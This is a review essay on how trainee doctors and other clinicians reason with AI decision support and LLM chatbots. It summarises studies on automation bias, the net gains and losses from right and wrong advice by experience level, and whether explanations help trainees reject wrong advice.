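# Trainee clinicians' reasoning and human oversight of AI decision support and alerts

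## How trainees learn to reason and where decision support enters

Clinical reasoning is the work of collecting information about a patient, interpreting it, and deciding on a diagnosis or treatment. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals do it, and they learn it largely by practising on real patients. Trainees (students and junior clinicians still in supervised training) now practise it alongside clinical decision support, which is software that gives advice about a particular patient. Such software may check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate, or mark suspicious areas on an X-ray. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, trainees have also had access to chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which answer clinical questions in free text.

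The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person has the ability and authority to check, reject or stop what the software proposes. This works only if the person can tell good advice from bad. Trainees are still gaining the knowledge to do so, partly through the same tasks that the software now helps with.

### A breathless patient

An invented case illustrates the steps of clinical reasoning. A 79-year-old woman comes to an emergency department at night after two days of worsening breathlessness, and a first-year doctor sees her. He finds that she has high blood pressure, swollen ankles, a fast pulse, a low oxygen level and crackles at the base of both lungs. Well before he finishes examining her, he has two explanations in mind, heart failure and, less likely, pneumonia. To test them, he orders blood work, a chest X-ray and an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical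 activity). The X-ray shows a slightly enlarged heart and a faint haziness on the left that he cannot explain. He diagnoses heart failure and prescribes a drug to clear the excess fluid.

By morning she is no better. On the ward round, the senior doctor asks about the previous weeks and learns that she has spent most of the last ten days in bed after a knee operation. One calf is larger than the other. A scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, and the first-year doctor revises the diagnosis and the treatment.

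Dual-process theory, the dominant model of diagnostic thinking, describes a fast mode that recognises patterns and a slow mode that analyses. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds little support for the common reading of this theory as a warning against the fast mode. Gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. Haste may therefore not explain the first-year doctor's mistake. If nothing in his memory linked a recent operation to breathlessness without chest pain, he could have thought for another hour without asking about her knee.

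### Illness scripts, and what a novice lacks

Researchers call a stored pattern of this kind an illness script. According to *Clinical reasoning in pharmacy*, a study of how pharmacists process a case, Feltovich and Barrows introduced the term in the 1980s. A script links the conditions that make a disease likely, what goes wrong in the body, and the consequences a clinician can observe. For pulmonary embolism, these are roughly recent surgery or bed rest, a clot in a lung artery, and breathlessness with a fast pulse and low oxygen.

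Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, describe how clinicians use illness scripts during a consultation. Early cues activate one or more scripts, mostly without the clinician's awareness. The clinician then compares each new finding with what the active script predicts. When they match closely, the clinician interprets the finding quickly and easily, and may assume other typical features are present without checking. A mismatch, such as a fever in a patient who seemed to have migraine, leads the clinician to consider a competing script and begin a slower search. Afterwards, the details of the case update the script.

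Swollen ankles and crackles activated the doctor's heart failure script, and nothing he found contradicted it strongly enough to make him consider another. He may reason differently next time, because his script for pulmonary embolism now includes an older woman who seemed to have heart failure. He could learn from the correction because he had committed to an answer, then found out that it was wrong and which question would have revealed the error.

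Repetition matters for the same reason. Lubarsky and colleagues advise that novices first see typical cases of common diseases, so that they build a sound template early. They want teachers to point out rarer presentations to learners at every stage, because the learners probably have no script for them yet. They also cite experiments by Chamberland and colleagues in which students who explained complex cases to themselves later diagnosed better, even without a supervisor's feedback. *Fostering clinical reasoning ability in preclinical students* lists too few patients and irregular, inconsistent expert feedback among the main limits on learning during clinical placements. Most research on scripts comes from medicine, but *Illness scripts in nursing* applies the same theory to nurses, whose reasoning also depends on setting and specialty.

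Studies of expertise, as Lubarsky and colleagues summarise them, find that experts differ from other clinicians in the content and organisation of their knowledge, not in general problem-solving skill or memory. This matters for oversight because an experienced physician who reads a suggestion of "heart failure" can compare it with a detailed illness script and notice what is missing. Sánchez cites a working memory limit of about four chunks of information. An expert can presumably hold a whole disease as one chunk, while a novice uses all four on separate findings.

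Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainees in general practice in Germany about their use of LLMs. The trainees most often checked the LLMs' answers against guidelines and established references, but they also relied on what they already knew. One said that to notice an error, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge."

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections with advice from a fictitious AI. On the study's index of automation bias, a value above 1 means that the AI pulled people towards wrong diagnoses. Medical students scored 1.4, physicians with up to five years' experience 1.2, and those with eleven years or more 0.9. Students were also the most likely to keep their own wrong answers when the AI was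 right. They were therefore more prone to both errors, which is roughly what one would expect of people who have little to check advice against. In every group, though, the good effects of the advice outweighed the bad.

Advice from software can also change what a trainee learns. If software had suggested pulmonary embolism at midnight, the woman would have been diagnosed several hours earlier. The doctor might have learned the same lesson sooner, or he might have accepted the answer and learned little. We can't tell which from script theory alone. Educators worry about three outcomes: deskilling (losing a skill), never-skilling (failing to develop a skill because the AI did the work) and mis-skilling (learning the AI's error as correct).

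### Four kinds of tool

A rule-based drug alert appears at the moment of decision, when a clinician orders a drug that interacts with another in the patient's record. People write the rules for these alerts in advance. When the doctor orders a blood thinner for the woman's clot, the system compares the order with her medication list. If the list includes ibuprofen for her knee, an alert warns of the risk of bleeding.

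Predictive risk scores enter much earlier. The software uses data already in the record, such as pulse, breathing rate and blood results, to estimate how likely the patient is to have or develop a condition. Many hospitals use such scores for sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to infection. The woman's fast pulse and breathing could raise her score before the doctor has formed a view, which could lead him to put infection first among his hypotheses. The scores vary widely in accuracy. Sánchez cites one sepsis model in hospital use that had an area under the curve of 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, meaning it had a 63% chance of ranking a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. A coin toss would have a 50% chance.

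Image detectors are used at the testing step to mark a region of an X-ray, a scan or a live video. In the woman's case, a detector might outline the haziness on the left as possible pneumonia. The evidence of benefit is strongest for this kind of tool. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, real-time detection during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. The software in that trial had a narrow task, though, and a detector can mark a patch on the woman's chest X-ray without providing any information about her calf.

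Trainees can use an LLM assistant at different stages of their work, to ask for possible diagnoses, a dose, or an explanation after the ward round. In the interviews by Dreher and colleagues, 14 of the 17 trainees used LLMs as a source of ideas, chiefly for further diagnoses to consider, and nine used them to check an assessment they had already made. One said that trainees alone in a practice are more inclined to ask the AI, whereas in hospital they ring the senior physician. The trainees mostly used free applications on their own devices, outside the practice's systems. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how LLMs can also help with feedback by drafting debriefing notes, and how trainees can use them to rehearse rare emergencies they may not meet on shift.

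Whether the trainee asked for the advice makes a practical difference. An alert arrives unasked when the software flags a patient or an order as needing attention. Drug alerts work this way, and so do risk scores once they pass a set threshold. Alerts can catch a danger that nobody was thinking about, but they interrupt, and many irrelevant ones make clinicians less attentive to them (alert fatigue). An LLM's answer depends on the question. If the doctor types in the ankles and the crackles but has never asked about the operation, the LLM can't take the operation into account. Even so, a list that includes pulmonary embolism might send him back to the bedside to ask. Image detectors can work either way, depending on whether the marks appear at once or only when the reader calls them up.

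Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez (2026), in *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, divide diagnosis into generating hypotheses and then testing them. They argue that a student who consults AI at the outset gets less practice at generating hypotheses, and recommend that students commit to their own list of diagnoses before using AI to challenge it. The argument fits script theory well, but they present the expected effects as conceptual rather than established.

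### Terms for accuracy and error

Studies of these tools often report four measures, and an example with invented figures shows how three of them relate. Suppose a sepsis score runs on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. It flags 40 of those 50 and 190 of the 950 without sepsis.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged: 760 of 950, also 80%.
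- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct: 40 of 230, or about 17%.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 correct alerts out of 206, about 4%. A trainee on a ward where sepsis is rare will therefore see mostly false alarms, even from a score with respectable sensitivity and specificity. Sánchez reports both measures from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading by two radiologists, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

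Calibration, the remaining measure, is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A first-year doctor who is "90% sure" of heart failure in each of ten breathless patients is well calibrated if nine of them have it. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez cite a randomised trial of 111 first- and second-year medical students in which misleading AI explanations lowered accuracy, and the students' confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

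Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The doctor would show automation bias if he read "possible pneumonia" on the X-ray and stopped examining the patient. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake.

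A commission error is acting on advice or an alert that is wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a false automated ECG reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases; in 10%, this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* limits the term to cases where clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. The broader definition suits trainees better, since they may have the contradicting finding in front of them and not recognise that it contradicts the advice.

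An omission error occurs when a clinician misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the woman buys her ibuprofen at a supermarket, so her record does not list it. The doctor orders the blood thinner, sees no alert, and concludes that the combination is safe.

### How many trainees use these tools

*Resident Physicians' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Implications for Medical Education* (McFarlane, Sadri and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups held in 2018 and 2019 with 56 residents (doctors in specialty training) at one New York hospital. Only 14 reported any experience with AI. Recent surveys give far higher figures, but all of them rely on trainees' self-reports, and several had very few respondents.

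The largest survey, reported in *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine* (Miwa, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026), covered first- and second-year residents from 546 Japanese hospitals in January 2025. Of the 2,850 who answered the relevant question, 39.4% used generative AI as a search engine in clinical work, and 13% of those users relied on it as a primary reference for possible diagnoses. Only about a third of the residents invited completed the survey, and the data are almost two years old, which is a long time for this technology.

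Smaller surveys tend to report more use. Xu, Speakman and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, collected 177 complete replies from students at 14 US medical schools in late 2024. They found that 88.7% had used ChatGPT, and 42.7% of those users had asked it for possible diagnoses. The estimated response rate was 2.3%, so students interested in AI may well be over-represented. *Exploring the use and perceived impact of artificial intelligence in medical internship* found that 76.9% of 307 Palestinian interns reported using AI daily or weekly. Aronoff and Mueller (2026), in *Resident resource use in clinical settings*, received 39 replies from about 445 residents at the University at Buffalo in June 2025. Of those 39, 59% frequently used OpenEvidence, a chatbot trained on medical journals, while 7.7% frequently used ChatGPT. Nearly 90% used UpToDate, a conventional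 online reference.

These percentages measure different things. Some count any past use, others count weekly use, and much of the use is for study rather than patient care. In *Large language model use in oral and maxillofacial surgery training*, a US survey with 81 replies, 51.9% of residents used an LLM at least monthly, but only 7.4% used it mainly for clinical work. The surveys also cover tools that trainees choose to open, and do not count the drug alerts and risk scores that trainees see because the hospital has installed them.

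In Xu and colleagues' survey, nearly half of the students who used ChatGPT said they cross-checked its answers half the time or less. Only 3.3% of the Palestinian interns had received any training in AI, and 97.5% of the surgical residents reported no instruction or guidance on LLMs during their residency.

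## How AI advice changes a trainee's decision

A trainee who sees AI advice after reaching an answer can keep a right answer, keep a wrong one, change a wrong answer to the right one, or change a right answer to a wrong one. Only the last two affect accuracy, so the net change is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers overturned. A gain of three correct answers per hundred cases could mean three corrections and no new mistakes, or thirteen corrections and ten new mistakes.

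### Corrections and overturned decisions

In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (Ziegner, Pape and colleagues, 2025), three residents at a university hospital in Leipzig each read 1,672 sets of X-rays of injured children. Two were paediatric surgery residents with three and six months' experience of such images, and the third was a radiology resident with two years' experience. For each set, they recorded an answer, looked at the marks made by commercial fracture-detection software, and answered again. They could not change their first answer.

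On their own, the residents were right in 87.5% of readings. After seeing the software's marks, they corrected a wrong answer in 4.1% of readings and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 1.5%, for a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. The average resident missed 100 of 936 fractures with the software, down from 129 without it.

Per 1,000 readings, that is 125 wrong answers, of which the residents corrected 41 (about a third), and 875 right answers, of which they gave up 15 (under 2%). The same accounting can be written as a formula:

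net change = (share wrong at first × share of those corrected) − (share right at first × share of those overturned)

The formula helps explain why the same software benefits better readers less. A reader who was right 95% of the time, and who corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones at the residents' rates, would make about 16 corrections and 16 new mistakes per 1,000 readings, for no net gain. An expert would probably abandon right answers less often than the residents did, but would still have few wrong answers to correct.

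The location of the software's errors also matters. Many of its false alarms were at growth plates and irregular toe bones, which Ziegner and colleagues say beginners find hard too, and advice can't correct a trainee who makes the same mistake as the software. In a separate set of 25 fractures of the radial condyle, a part of the elbow where a missed break can cause lasting damage, the software found only 68%.

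Studies that compare a group using AI with a group without it usually report only the net effect, which can still show whether the advice helped on balance.

### Gains for students and residents

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) randomised 68 students at Marburg, Germany. Half diagnosed three written cases with ChatGPT-4o and any other resources they liked. The other half could use anything except an LLM, and mostly used Google and a medical reference site. Students with the LLM put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% in the control group. They also did slightly better than ChatGPT alone (71.6%), so they were not simply copying its first suggestion.

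The size of the gap depends partly on the cases and the scoring. One case described granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. No control student ranked it first, while 85.3% of those with the LLM did. The cases came from public teaching material, which may have been in the model's training data. When the raters accepted plausible diagnoses as well as correct ones, the gap shrank to 86.3% with the LLM against 77.5% without it. Students with the LLM also took longer, averaging 505 seconds per case against 287 for the control group.

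Schramm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich compared doctors with different amounts of experience, according to a May 2026 report by the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope. Twelve doctors read 40 brain MRI scans with confirmed diagnoses. They wrote down what they saw and their three most likely diagnoses, then revised the list after GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses based on their descriptions. Neurology and neurosurgery residents, who had no formal radiology training, listed the right diagnosis in 43.2% of cases before the advice and 62.6% after it. Radiology residents went from 59.6% to 74.4%, and neuroradiologists went from 83.1% to 87.5%, though the neuroradiologists' change could be due to chance.

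The least experienced group's accuracy rose by more than four times as many percentage points as the neuroradiologists'. Much of the difference arose because the least experienced group started with more wrong answers. The groups were much more alike in the net share of wrong answers they corrected, which was 34% for residents from outside radiology, 36% for radiology residents and 26% for neuroradiologists.

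The LLM worked only from the doctors' text, so its accuracy depended on what they had written. When Schramm's team ran the descriptions through three models, the models were right in 79% to 84% of cases with the neuroradiologists' descriptions, but in 63% to 67% with those of residents from outside radiology. Those residents ended up about as accurate as the models, while the neuroradiologists ended up more accurate than the models. A trainee who overlooks a finding leaves it out of the description, just as the first-year doctor would have left out the breathless woman's knee operation.

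### Trials that found no benefit

Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, tested an LLM under time pressure. Eight teams, totalling 41 final-year students in Finland, worked through 18 simulated trauma scenarios, four teams with ChatGPT-4o mini and four without. The LLM made the teams neither more accurate nor faster. Every team answered correctly in 14 scenarios, which left little room for improvement. In three of the other four, no team with the LLM gave the right answer, while at least half of the teams without it did; in the fourth, the teams with the LLM did better.

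Facilitators noticed that teams with the LLM talked less, and that students sometimes turned to the laptop and read its output in silence. They gave these teams a median teamwork score of 3.5 out of 5, compared with 5 for teams without the LLM. The difference was not statistically significant, and the facilitators knew which teams had the LLM. Confidence rose in both groups, but more among students without the LLM. The trial had only four teams in each group, too few to support firm conclusions. Students with the LLM complained of vague answers, which may be because they typed short, general questions in Finnish into a small free model.

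A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, had a similar result with more experienced people. Fifty attending and resident physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. In the accounting above, the physicians who used GPT-4 probably corrected too few wrong answers rather than abandoning too many right ones.

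Advice can also be sound but too hard for a novice to carry out. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) studied an ultrasound machine that labels the heart's structures, grades the image and suggests how to move the probe. Fourteen novices, mostly first-year emergency medicine residents, and ten experienced residents in their second or third year scanned volunteers with and without guidance. The novices took a median of 136 seconds with guidance and 75 without, and their images were no better with it. The experienced residents found the correct imaging plane in 60% of scans with guidance and 37% without.

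Lenning and colleagues suspect that the novices, who had received only 20 minutes of teaching, lacked the hand skills to act on the suggestions. In earlier studies, beginners who practised with similar guidance for longer did get better images, so the result probably applies to a trainee's first attempts but not to all later ones.

### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a rating presented as the output of a new AI product, though the AI was simulated. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

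When the AI's suggestion was correct, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 81.3%, and very experienced readers 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, the figures were 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. The gap between inexperienced and very experienced readers was therefore about 26 points with wrong suggestions, compared with less than 3 points with correct ones.

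These figures compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. Some of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from losing helpful suggestions, and it doesn't show how many right decisions the readers overturned. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez points out. If they had been wrong once in 20 cases and the readers had reacted in the same way, the inexperienced readers would have been right about 77% of the time and the very experienced about 80%. Rare errors have little effect on average accuracy, but a patient whose image gets a wrong suggestion still faces the same risk of a misreading.

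Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that wrong AI estimates reduced junior residents' accuracy much more than senior residents'. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either sound or deliberately wrong. Junior residents, in their first three years, chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. Senior residents, in years four and five, had all completed a breast imaging rotation and chose correctly in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively. In cancer cases, junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% with a sound estimate to 48% with a wrong one.

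The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate on a five-point scale. The senior group's median rating was 5 for sound estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while the junior group's medians were 4 and 3. The juniors somewhat sensed when an estimate was wrong, but often not enough to reject it. The residents read written descriptions rather than images, and a resident who must first find the lesion might behave differently.

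Researchers planted the errors in both of these experiments, but in the rheumatology trial ChatGPT made the error on its own. One case described a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and ChatGPT usually listed juvenile idiopathic arthritis first, a disease that begins in childhood. The share of students in the LLM group with the right diagnosis fell from 73.5% before they used ChatGPT to 52.9% afterwards. The advice clearly did harm in this case, although the trial as a whole showed a net gain of 45 points. Two students asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their original, correct answer. They knew, or at least suspected, that there was such a limit, which could expose the error.

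Clinicians also defer to human advice in this way. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. Evidence is missing for some professions. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers (the staff who perform ultrasound scans), no experiment has yet given them deliberately incorrect AI suggestions during live scanning.

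### Confidence without a better answer

AI advice may change a trainee's confidence without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents in Romania each graded 223 breasts. Four weeks later, they graded the same breasts again, this time with an AI's output and their own earlier answers. Across the 2,230 pairs of readings, confidence rose in 16.7% and fell in 2.6%, while the BI-RADS category changed in 9.7%.

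Of the 216 categories the residents changed, 131 moved closer to the grade that two experts had agreed on and 80 moved farther away, a net improvement in about 2% of all readings. The benefit was clearer for breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough to consider a biopsy. The residents placed 72.0% of these in the suspicious categories before AI advice and 82.3% after it. The standard was expert opinion, not a tissue diagnosis.

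In 325 readings the residents changed only their confidence, and in 83% of these they said the reason was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. Becoming more confident is a risk when a resident is wrong, because they may not ask a senior colleague to look.

The study had no control arm in which residents reread the images without AI. Rereading an image can raise confidence by itself, and so can seeing one's own earlier answer. The study therefore can't show how much of the change the AI caused.

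Before students in the rheumatology trial used ChatGPT, the more confident they were in a diagnosis, the more likely it was to be correct. Afterwards, their average confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10, and this link disappeared. Average confidence still roughly matched average accuracy, so a supervisor who looked only at the averages would have judged the students well calibrated, even though their confidence in a particular case no longer indicated whether the diagnosis needed checking.

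Confidence remained more informative in the fracture study. The residents mostly changed answers they had been unsure about, and two of the three became significantly less confident when they gave up a right answer for a wrong one. A supervisor could use this, because a trainee who feels less confident after changing an answer on the software's advice has a good reason to ask for a second opinion.

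Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, looked at whether students know when AI has helped them. After a lecture on AI and its limitations, 185 second-year medical students, who had not yet begun clinical placements, ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students with unchanged accuracy did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students did not appear to reliably tell helpful from harmful influence.

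The ratings may not support quite so strong a conclusion. Students who changed their ranking after using the chatbot and then reported its influence were correct, and the ratings measured how much the AI influenced them, not whether that influence was good. Even so, a teacher could not have used the ratings to identify the 26 students who ended up worse off.

### Do the least experienced gain and lose the most?

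There are good reasons to expect novices to gain more than experts from right advice and to lose more from wrong advice. Novices start with more wrong answers, so right advice can correct more of them. When the advice is wrong, they have fewer and less detailed illness scripts to compare it with. The larger loss is less certain than it seems, though, because novices also have fewer right answers to give up, so they lose more than experts only if they abandon those answers at a sufficiently higher rate.

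Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, tested the effects of right and wrong advice separately. In an online study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers (the professionals who take X-rays) judged whether images of the arm or hand were abnormal, first without advice and then after seeing the output of an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. When the AI was right, the students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and the qualified radiographers' by 14.7. When it was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. The students said they had changed their minds after 32.7% of the AI's diagnoses, compared with 19.3% for the qualified radiographers.

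The students lost a net 16% of their initially correct answers, compared with 6% for the qualified radiographers. The students did not gain more from correct advice than the radiographers did, even though they had more room to improve. The study has clear weaknesses. Each participant judged only three examinations, often on a phone, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

False AI marks on brain scans also affected some readers more than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 cases. When the AI had marked something that was not an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among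 very experienced readers.

The table shows the comparisons by experience. The figures are changes in percentage points and cannot be compared across rows because the tasks and baselines differ.

| Study and kind of advice | Least experienced group | Most experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, LLM suggestions as they came (AuntMinnieEurope) | +19.4 | +4.4 |
| Limb X-rays, right advice (Rainey and colleagues) | +13.0 | +14.7 |
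| Heart ultrasound, correct imaging plane (Lenning and colleagues) | +9 (not significant) | +23 |
| Limb X-rays, wrong advice (Rainey and colleagues) | −9.6 | −4.3 |
| Brain scans, false marks, share called unremarkable (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*) | −40.0 | 0 |
| Mammograms, wrong against right advice (Dratsch and colleagues) | −59.9 | −36.8 |
| Written breast cases, wrong against right advice (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | −32.0 | −1.4 |

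The evidence that less experienced clinicians lose more from wrong AI advice is more consistent than the evidence that they gain more from AI advice. The least experienced group lost the most in all four comparisons with wrong advice. The protection from experience ranged from almost complete in the written breast cases to only partial in the mammography experiment.

The evidence is mixed on whether the least experienced gain most from AI advice. They did on the brain scans, and Hayden and colleagues likewise found that the students who had done worst before using the chatbot benefited most. Some of those students would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway, since a very low first score is often partly bad luck. The results for limb X-rays and heart ultrasound do not fit the pattern, and neither do those of the ear-infection study with the fictitious AI, in which students were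 the most likely to keep a wrong answer when the advice was right. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and similarly concluded that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support, but that the results are inconsistent.

Novices lose more from wrong advice, but whether they do worse with AI overall depends on how often the advice is wrong. Based on the figures from Rainey and colleagues, the students would do as well with AI as without it if the AI was right about 42% of the time. For the qualified radiographers, the figure is about 23%. Most systems in clinical use should easily exceed both thresholds on ordinary cases, but they may not on unusual ones, such as the subtle elbow fractures, where a trainee is also least able to notice the error.

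## Whether explanations, training and warnings help people reject wrong advice

Trainees must notice that advice is wrong before they can reject it, and three proposed safeguards are meant to help them notice. An explanation shows the reasons behind the advice so that the trainee can check them. A course in AI teaches how such software works and where it fails. A warning prompts the trainee to look again, either every time or only when the software's confidence is lower. These safeguards are of little use if they only make trainees distrust all advice, because trainees would then reject correct advice too.

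### Explanations given to novices

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical placements to three groups. Each student answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no help, another read correct AI-generated explanations, and a third read misleading ones, which often used true premises to support a wrong answer.

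The students were right 21% of the time without help, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones, according to *Study*, a news report on the trial by Solan (2026). Students given misleading explanations chose the option the explanation argued for in 70% of their wrong answers. This was about 64% of all their answers, compared with about 20% in the group without help. With the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students chose the targeted option, compared with 42% with the less persuasive ones.

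Correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by about the same amount, from 1.42 to 1.9 on a three-point scale. With correct explanations, students were still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Misleading explanations left them similarly confident in both, so a student who asked for help only when unsure would have missed many of the errors.

The group without help scored about as well as someone guessing among four or five options. These students had very little knowledge to check an explanation against, so the result may not apply to trainees who know more. Teng's team also made every explanation either fully correct or fully wrong, whereas real LLM output often mixes the two.

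Correct explanations helped surprisingly little. Students followed the misleading ones in nearly two-thirds of their answers, and one would expect them to follow correct ones at least as often. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, connect the lack of benefit with evidence that ready-made answers lead to shallower knowledge. Shallower knowledge could explain why students remember less later, but not why they chose another option with the right reasoning in front of them. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to an answer. The claim that misleading explanations do harm is therefore better supported than the claim that correct ones are useless.

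### What the reasons add to the answer

Teng and colleagues compared explained advice with no advice, so their trial can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. The researchers gave 257 students in the fourth to sixth years of a Chinese medical school 15 multiple-choice prescribing questions each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Every student saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and a random half also saw an explanation. The researchers planted no errors in the advice. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the question bank, while the students averaged 61.7% on a short test beforehand.

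One question described a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack, slightly raised cholesterol and very high triglycerides, another fat in the blood. GPT-4o favoured atorvastatin, which mainly lowers cholesterol, over fenofibrate, which mainly lowers triglycerides. Its explanation repeated his blood results accurately and gave reasons for preferring atorvastatin. A student could check the results against the question, but to judge the conclusion they also had to know when high triglycerides become more urgent to treat than raised cholesterol.

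Students divided 100 points among the five options before and after seeing the advice. Accuracy was the share of points on the correct option. Explanations raised it from 87.4% to 93.7% when GPT-4o was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when GPT-4o was wrong. Since GPT-4o was right in 73% of decisions, the average effect was:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 percentage points

The break-even point is the AI accuracy, p, at which the gain equals the loss:

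p × 6.3 = (1 − p) × 4.9, so p = 4.9 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 44%

By this calculation, explanations help on average as long as the AI is right at least 44% of the time. They do harm in some cases, though, as we can see when we take the students' first answers into account.

| Student's first answer | GPT-4o's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
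| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Almost all of the benefit went to students who started with a wrong answer. Those who started with the right one stood to gain 0.6 points if the AI agreed with them and to lose 14.4 if it didn't. Explanations would help on the questions a student had already got right only if the AI was right on about 96% of them. The published averages imply that GPT-4o was right on about 84%. Students can't use this to decide when to skip an explanation, because they don't know which of their first answers are right.

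Khanna and colleagues also looked at which students lost the most. Students with above-median accuracy but below-median confidence gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, for a net loss of 0.7. Students with low accuracy and high confidence had a net gain of 9.9. This would be an awkward result for teachers, who generally want able students to have some doubt. But the analysis was exploratory, and the combined effect of explanation, accuracy and confidence was not statistically significant.

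To explain why wrong explanations persuade students, the researchers assume that an LLM writes equally fluently whether it is right or wrong, and that students still take fluency as a sign of accuracy. An unsure colleague, by contrast, tends to hesitate or hedge, which is a cue for the listener to be careful. The researchers estimated the accuracy students attributed to GPT-4o from how far the students moved their points. When its advice was wrong, students treated it as 79.2% accurate with an explanation and 75.8% accurate without one. When its advice was right, they treated it as 88.2% and 83.9% accurate, respectively. Students therefore trusted it somewhat too much even without explanations, which added only three or four percentage points.

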